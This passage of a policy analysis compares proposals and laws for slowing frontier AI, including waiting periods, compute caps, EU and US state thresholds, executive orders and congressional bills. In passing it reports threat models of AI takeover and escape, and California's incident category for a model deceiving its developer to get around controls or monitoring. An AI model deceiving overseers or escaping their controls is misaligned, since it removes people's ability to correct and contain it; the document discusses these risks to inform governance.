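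Westover adds that a rival could steal a company's algorithms before the company had trained a dangerous model, so a test of the finished model would come too late to protect the algorithms. There can also be a lot of security work to do. When Anthropic delayed its next model and moved staff to security, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

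Another deadline is when open-weight models catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In cyber operations the gap was six to seven months, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

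When a leading company finds that its model is dangerous, the public may be able to download a similar one three to seven months later. The company's safeguards won't apply to that model. Other defences, such as repairing vulnerable software, can still reduce the harm, but if they take nine months and begin only when the trigger fires, they will be two to six months late.

### Amodei's waiting period

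Amodei's proposals include a waiting period during which developers could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei thinks companies need to slow down, but he rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely.

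Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and the company may lengthen the period.

Companies continue their research with the previous model during the wait. If a new model would double a company's research speed, then in a 60-day wait the company does work that would have taken 30 days with the new model, so it loses 30 days. If the new model would speed up research by only 5 per cent, the company loses about three days. This is a good feature for a compromise, because people who doubt that AI will speed up research much should also expect the wait to cause little delay.

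Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The project assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
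| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These medians come from wide distributions. Using the same organisation's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They point out that Amodei, in his first essay on pacing in September, hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". By their estimate, his proposed wait would gain about a third of a year.

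Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that even if all research stopped during each wait, people would gain only 84 extra days over six generations of models. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay or stop regardless of what its competitors do.

The delays also depend on how strongly AI speeds up research. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts is July 2027. In ronbodkin's own model, AI is slower to learn which experiments will have real value, and the date is February 2029. If that is right, the wait may gain less time, but more time is available without it.

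Anthropic's other recent delay should matter less. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland's model probably understates the effect a little. The estimate is small because the company's researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime and can use them when training starts.

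Amodei's wording would need tightening before it could become law, because a company could divide a large improvement into small steps and argue that none of them was significant. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each model with the last one that completed a required waiting period, which would prevent this. The wait starts when the developer files a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, and lasts 10 days at first and possibly 90 later. Until it ends, the company may use the model only for safety testing, except in emergencies. Such a wait would do more than Amodei's proposal to give testers time before a dangerous model acts inside the company.

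### The case for limiting research now

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes conditional from unconditional pacing. Conditional pacing slows development only when a condition is met, such as a model reaching a capability threshold or receiving a bad risk assessment. Unconditional pacing applies the same limit throughout.

Westover makes the main argument for starting without a trigger. He compares planning to halt near the danger to driving towards a cliff and braking at the last moment. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. In the formula's example, if safeguards take 15 months instead of nine, the threshold needs a factor of almost 23. With a factor of 8, the danger would arrive six months before the safeguards.

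He also doubts that anyone would slow down, since he expects auditors under pressure to approve weak safety cases. Regulators might also treat some companies more leniently for reasons unrelated to safety. If a company can avoid scrutiny by not releasing its models or not running risky tests, the public may know less about what AI can do.

A promise to stop later is also hard for rivals to believe. A company that slows down now shows that it is serious, because rivals can see what it is giving up. If everyone waits for a trigger, the halt may come as a surprise and leave too little time to negotiate with other countries. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that pauses that depend on what other companies do are not always easier to obtain than a simple pause, because companies have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which they seldom do.

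Westover thinks the evidence for slowing down is already sufficient, and cites OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, and detecting a capability takes three months and responding takes another nine, the rule has to begin immediately.

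Larsen and Dean (2026) make the most detailed proposal for an immediate limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid AI self-improvement) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough, and would use it to establish a more durable policy.

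Companies would move most of the compute to other uses. In an example with a slightly looser limit, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of the total, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Each company would record what its chips do, classify the work and publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

A cap on AI R&D compute slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period before deployment has most effect later, when new models are much better researchers than old ones. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, but if one were clearly more feasible politically, they would accept that one.

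### What would an immediate limit cost?

An immediate limit costs money even if the danger is decades away, so people who doubt the danger have little reason to accept it. The loss could also last longer than the limit. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" from which the industry would struggle to recover. That argument is much weaker against a cap, which lets companies keep selling their products and gives them more compute to do so.

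An early pause comes when safety efforts achieve relatively little. It also keeps people from learning when the critical period will come, as *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out. The paper recommends adjustable measures instead, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would still prefer a global pause, but argues that if nobody can get one, safety-minded companies should keep their lead and use it to stop at the last possible moment. The AI systems available to help with alignment research will be most capable then. That moment is hard to recognise. If the companies' estimate of the remaining time is wrong by more than the length of their lead, they will either stop too late or use up the lead too soon.

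The added benefit of limiting capability research depends partly on how much service customers are willing to lose. In Gan's model, a company can greatly reduce the danger without delaying capabilities by moving compute from customers to safety research. Under the same limit on lost services, the best tested rule that also cuts capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. Larsen and Dean's cap would do more only if the government accepted a longer delay and larger losses for customers later.

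Foreign competition is a serious objection to a year's delay. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A year's delay could therefore erase the whole lead, unless China also slowed down, as Westover expects it would.

Parrack argues that the more important advantage is in computing power, where the United States leads China by about nine to one. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then spend part of its lead on safety and still keep up. This works only if the compute advantage lasts, and Parrack considers cases where export controls fail or China pools its chips while American companies can't. Lifland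 thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

A conditional halt postpones the problem of competition until AI is more powerful, when losing a lead could be much worse.

A cap is hard to verify because the same experiment can improve both safety and capability. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capability, but they admit that many cases are borderline. Leicht thinks companies could game such limits fairly easily. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reports 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, two-fifths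 more than the cap allows.

A waiting period is no easier to verify. Auditors would have to check that no internal work uses the restricted model, that research done by the public version doesn't get back to the company, and that the company has no hidden compute. A capability-triggered halt on training requires similar checks. Lifland therefore wants companies to start publishing verified records of their compute now, whichever kind of limit governments eventually choose. Publishing them would add to the rule's ongoing burden, but without such records a pessimist has little reason to trust a promise to stop when a trigger fires.

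## What do laws already in force make conditional on capability?

Existing laws make few duties conditional on what a model can do. Laws in three American states cover companies based on training compute and revenue, and impose much the same duties whether or not a company's models are dangerous. The European Union has a capability test but relies on a compute figure to start the process. The US government has begun to measure one dangerous capability directly, but the steps that follow are voluntary.

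### The European test for systemic risk

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives companies that offer general-purpose models some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Under Article 51, these extra duties depend on capability. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This trigger is unusual because it depends on how a model compares with other models, not on how dangerous it is. The most advanced model would meet it even if every leading model were harmless, and a model that could help someone build a weapon might stop meeting it once better models appeared.

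The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The model in the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the European threshold but not the American states' threshold of 10^26. A provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

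The Act lets the Commission change the compute figure without a new law, because better algorithms make any such figure out of date. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission can therefore designate a model partly because many people use it, which is a reason to worry about its failures but is little evidence of its abilities.

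A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons, which gives the rule an exit.

### Risk tiers and enforcement in Europe

Once a model has systemic risk, a second set of capability triggers can apply under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign that year. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while the rest have to show it some other way.

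Under the code, each company defines risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, though it may use other criteria for risks that tiers don't suit. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company has to describe the safeguards each tier would require and allow a safety margin. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. This is close to a complete capability-triggered rule, except that the company writes the tiers.

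The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk and order a model off the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

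Before August 2026, the Commission depended on cooperation. On 1 June, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the European rules cover a broader range of models, risks and harms than any existing US state law.

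### How California enforces thresholds that companies write

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

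The statute requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The statute doesn't set any of these thresholds or safeguards itself. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions specific abilities, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading the developer's control, but no duty begins just because a model acquires one of them.

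The law makes promises that used to be voluntary legally enforceable. Suppose a company's framework says that it will add safeguards before releasing any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus. If it releases such a model without them, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A rival whose framework sets the threshold at a fivefold increase could legally release an equally capable model without those safeguards. The maximum penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that must have a framework.

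The scope test excludes many capable models. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one very large model, but its framework and its public reports on new models have to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026. The law's whistleblower protections are broader because they also cover dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models. A company with $400 million in revenue would not need a framework even for a model above 10^26 operations. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this may require another law.

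Some other duties begin when a particular event occurs. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents on the law's list involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. The developer may then have a duty before anyone is hurt, but only to report the incident.

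An earlier draft was closer to a capability-triggered rule. Amendments described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded their capability thresholds and to document what they did about it. The final law requires summaries of risk assessments and their results, which might reveal the same thing less directly. Legislators also dropped independent audits and the attorney general's power to adjust the scope test, according to a later analysis by the same committee. Starting by January 2027, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

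### May a company loosen its own threshold?

California and New York both let a company loosen its threshold without anyone's approval. If the change to its framework is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The company that promised safeguards at a twofold increase in a novice's chance of success might find that its new model gives a 2.5-fold increase. It could then raise the threshold to threefold, release the model without the safeguards and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. Neither statute specifies whether the old or new threshold applies before publication, so a court might have to decide whether the release was legal. The public might learn of the change sooner, because the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments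 when it releases the model.

Companies also have a reason to keep their promises vague, as many already are, because a court can more easily tell when a company has broken a precise one. A company can also keep its stricter promises in a separate document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

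*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. This is a good argument for letting companies propose thresholds while the science is immature, but a weaker one for letting them loosen a threshold after seeing a model's test results, when they have the most to gain from doing so.

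### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as rewritten in 2026, copies California's scope tests and most of its duties, including the 30-day rule for changes. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million after a first violation. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

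New York also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and these required contents are the same however dangerous the model is. The company must also pay a share of the regulator's costs.

Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that it closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could find that a company had ignored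 its own threshold, but they would have much less basis for objecting that the threshold was set too high.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5. A state law built on company frameworks can therefore win support from both parties, but the votes are weak evidence that capability triggers can too, because the law mostly imposes ongoing requirements such as reporting and audits. Legislators did not have to agree on which capability would require a company to stop.

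### From a compute rule to a cyber benchmark in Washington

The first federal rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, used compute as its trigger. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which made some allowance for that field's special danger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*).

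*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. This process is voluntary, although the administration had considered requiring a safety process before release after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, according to CSIS.

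This order has a more direct capability trigger than any of the state laws, since it specifies what to measure and which official sets the threshold. But it doesn't oblige a developer to do anything when a model reaches the threshold. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Its binding instructions are to federal agencies, and most of these instructions have fixed deadlines of 30 or 60 days.

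Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass, and it avoids publishing a guide to what attackers find useful. But outsiders can't check whether officials have moved the threshold, so a secret trigger is a poor basis for a bargain between people who distrust each other's judgement. The voluntary framework was ready by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

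A company may find a voluntary review hard to refuse. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a pending bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The government can also use other powers without a trigger agreed in advance. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government issued an export control directive blocking foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable. As CSIS describes it, the directive applied to two existing models, so developers could not have planned for it as they could for a published threshold.

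### The White House Accord and the auditor deadline

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

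The companies later agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. These deadlines apply regardless of what the companies' models can do. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

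The accord calls for companies to monitor capabilities, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to fix the problems they find, but it doesn't set a capability level at which they must stop. An auditor could still make the state laws easier to enforce by finding evidence that a company had broken its own published framework.

### What starts each duty

| Law or measure | Scope test | Capability trigger | Main obligation | Who decides |
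|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | General-purpose models on the EU market | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate models | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model. Binding | The provider notifies the Commission, which can reject its arguments |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign, for models with systemic risk | Tiers that the company defines | Apply the safeguards for each tier, and do not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. Signing is voluntary | The company, under Commission supervision |
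| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations. Framework duties also require revenue above $500 million | None in the statute. The company sets its own | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and incidents. Binding | The company sets thresholds, and the attorney general enforces them |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | None in the statute. The company sets its own | Similar to California, plus a disclosure statement and fees. Binding | The company sets thresholds, and the attorney general enforces them |
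| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Closely follows California and New York | None in the statute. The company sets its own | Similar duties, plus yearly outside audits from 2028. Binding | The company sets thresholds, auditors check compliance and the attorney general enforces the law |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Report training, security and test results. Was binding | The federal government |
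| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Developers that choose to take part | A threshold on a classified cyber benchmark | Give the government early access. Voluntary | The director of the NSA |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six signatories | None | Set up controls, hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, arrange board oversight. Voluntary | The companies |

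## How could a new law switch obligations on later?

American laws now in force let companies write their own capability thresholds, and the one federal threshold leads only to a voluntary process. A legislature that wanted a binding trigger would have to choose who decides that a model has met it. It could make that decision in the statute itself, leave it to an agency, rely on a certificate from an independent tester, or let the obligations begin on a set date unless it votes to stop them.

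### Who declares that a model has met the trigger?

A trigger fixed in the statute resists political pressure best, because no official has to make a politically risky decision when a dangerous model arrives. But it can't keep up with changes in technology. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes American export controls of the 1990s that defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually operations per second became an obsolete measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

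The drafters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, tried to account for the falling amount of compute needed to reach a given capability. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But this clause would gradually have covered many small companies, whether or not their models were dangerous. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

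An agency can follow the science more easily, since it can weigh new evidence and drop a test that has stopped working, but it is also easier to pressure. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, gives the job to an Under Secretary of Commerce appointed by the Commerce Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the definitions creates this office. An official with so little independence may struggle to stop a leading American company's model.

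Independent testers are less exposed to politics, but the companies they test may choose or pay them. There are also too few of them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a private market for this work does not yet exist, so the government should do the testing first and hand it over to private testers gradually, if at all.

If the law sets a default start date, political deadlock no longer favours the developer, because the obligations begin unless Congress passes another law to stop them. That law would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress can't reserve an easier veto for itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in INS v. Chadha (1983) that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision alone. The drawback is that the date doesn't depend on what models can do. People who doubt the danger would pay for safeguards even if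 it never appeared, so a default date works better as a backstop in case an agency misses its deadline.

### What American courts allow

Congress has long passed laws that take effect only when someone finds that a condition holds. In Field v. Clark (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let in sugar, coffee and some other goods free of duty until the President found that the exporting country taxed American products unreasonably. The Court reasoned that Congress had decided what would happen, and the President only determined whether the condition had arisen. In J.W. Hampton v. United States (1928), an importer of barium dioxide objected when the President raised the duty from four cents a pound to six. The law told the President to adjust duties to offset differences between production costs at home and abroad. The Court upheld it because Congress had given him an "intelligible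 principle" to follow.

A capability trigger fits this pattern well. Congress would set the obligations and describe the capability, and an agency would determine whether a model has it. The description need not be exact, since "significant" help with a weapon is hardly more difficult to identify than "unreasonable" taxes were.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much power in only two decisions, both in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and leave the details to agencies. The Court kept the older test in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), but a cautious drafter would still describe the dangerous capability in the statute instead of telling an agency to define "frontier model" as it likes.

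Relying on a private tester's certificate raises a separate problem, because the Constitution limits the government power a law can give to private parties. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set binding terms for their rivals. In Consumers' Research, it allowed a private company to help run a federal fund because the agency still made the final decisions. So a law is safest if it treats the certificate as evidence the agency can reject.

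Before Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), courts accepted any reasonable agency interpretation of an unclear statute. Now they decide for themselves which interpretation is best. In 2010, the Energy Department ruled that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was not small, and a court deferred to the department. Today the court would choose between the two definitions itself. An agency that stretched "frontier model" to cover a cheap but capable model would risk having a court reject its definition, unless Congress had expressly authorised it to define the term. Courts still defer to agencies on facts, so an agency is less likely to be overruled when it finds that a model meets a fixed description than when it changes the description.

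Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency update the "technical conditions" for coverage. In this example, the agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability threshold to cover a new kind of AI that is highly capable with little compute. A sceptical court could decide that Congress never clearly approved this expansion. Drafters can reduce this risk by naming capability tests in the statute from the start, even if the first threshold uses compute.

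Changing a threshold is slow even when nobody sues. An agency normally has to publish its proposal and answer comments, which takes from several months to several years, and then wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. White House review of an important rule typically adds several months. Congress can shorten these steps by statute, and agencies can skip some of them for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it restricted chip sales to China. Finding that a model meets an existing threshold should be much quicker than making a new rule, which is another reason to define the threshold early.

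### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

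| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies (July text) | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What permits a block | Danger from the model, without binding federal safety standards | Lack of approval | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger in the Commerce Secretary's judgement |
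| When duties begin | Company frameworks a year after enactment (July text) | Approval comes before each release | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) directs the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms when reviewing the compute threshold. But it only lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

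The bill also leaves a large judgement to the verifiers, who must assess whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier cost example, the pessimist put the chance of disaster from an unprotected capability at 30 per cent and the doubter about harm put it at 2 per cent. Two honest verifiers with those views could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, so the bill would move the original dispute from Congress to the verifiers without settling it. The verifiers do have reason to be careful, since they can lose their licences if a model they approved proves inadequately protected or their methods become obsolete. Companies that break the bill's reporting rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

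MONITOR is simpler for the regulator because the developer must get approval before release and gains nothing from delay. But it's a poor compromise for people who doubt the danger, since every covered model needs approval, including harmless ones.

The SAFE draft goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models both before companies use them internally and before release. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as compute. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

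A bound on growth could delay a model by months. On the capability index discussed earlier, Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points between November 2025 and April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. If CAISI had limited Anthropic to 20 points a year, the company could not have reached that score until September. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the power to set such a bound does not depend on any particular capability, so it is closer to pacing than to a trigger. CAISI could make it a trigger by announcing in advance which finding would put the bound into effect.

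The 18-month delay is the draft's biggest weakness. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in that time. A law passed in January 2027 would take full effect in July 2028, a year after the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts. The emergency power would be available sooner. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, says it would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". But if the evaluators start work only when the later measures take effect, the Secretary would have to rely largely on company disclosures to recognise that danger. Starting the testing before the standards would help.

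None of the three bills is likely to become law in its present form. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Senate leaders are also negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that this bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that a company could challenge a block on a model in federal court.

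### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review this test for coverage at least once a year. Anthropic also wrote that a capability threshold "may make sense" as dangerous models become cheaper to train, but it did not commit to one.

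Under one of the framework's several options for blocking a model, the agency could act only on specified violations, such as a missing risk report or an independent evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk. This protects companies from officials with a grudge, which is a reasonable concern after the government's June directive on Mythos and Fable. That month, as ARI recounts, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. But this option also prevents the agency from correcting an evaluator's mistakes. In the earlier testing example, a test missed 20 of 100 dangerous models. If the company's paperwork was in order, the agency could not stop any of those 20, even if its own staff suspected they were dangerous.

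*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a narrower standard in a draft bill that Anthropic later showed to members of Congress. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's controls. If a model could guide a novice through a year of work on a virus, the danger would be foreseeable, but the company could argue that it was not imminent.

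Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic’s draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

OpenAI also published a blueprint in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would have Congress adopt the main rules of the state laws, override the states, and make CAISI the government's leading evaluator of frontier models. The Institute objects that the government's test could not block a release, that developers could go ahead once a deadline had passed, and that important terms are undefined. The deadline reverses MONITOR's arrangement, because inaction by an overworked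 or reluctant agency would help the developer.

CAISI would also have to measure recursive self-improvement, but no accepted measure exists, as the spread of METR's estimates for Anthropic showed. Congress could pay for better measurement before it attaches any obligation to the result. A bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track trends in recursive self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. People who doubt the danger have little reason to object, since monitoring costs far less than restrictions.

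### Cheap compliance and regulation of companies

Under O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal, obligations would begin when AI tools make compliance cheap. If 400 small developers each needed a $2 million trial, the total would be $800 million. A tool that tested each developer's model for $10,000 would reduce that to $4 million. Such a trigger could win over people who object mainly to the cost.

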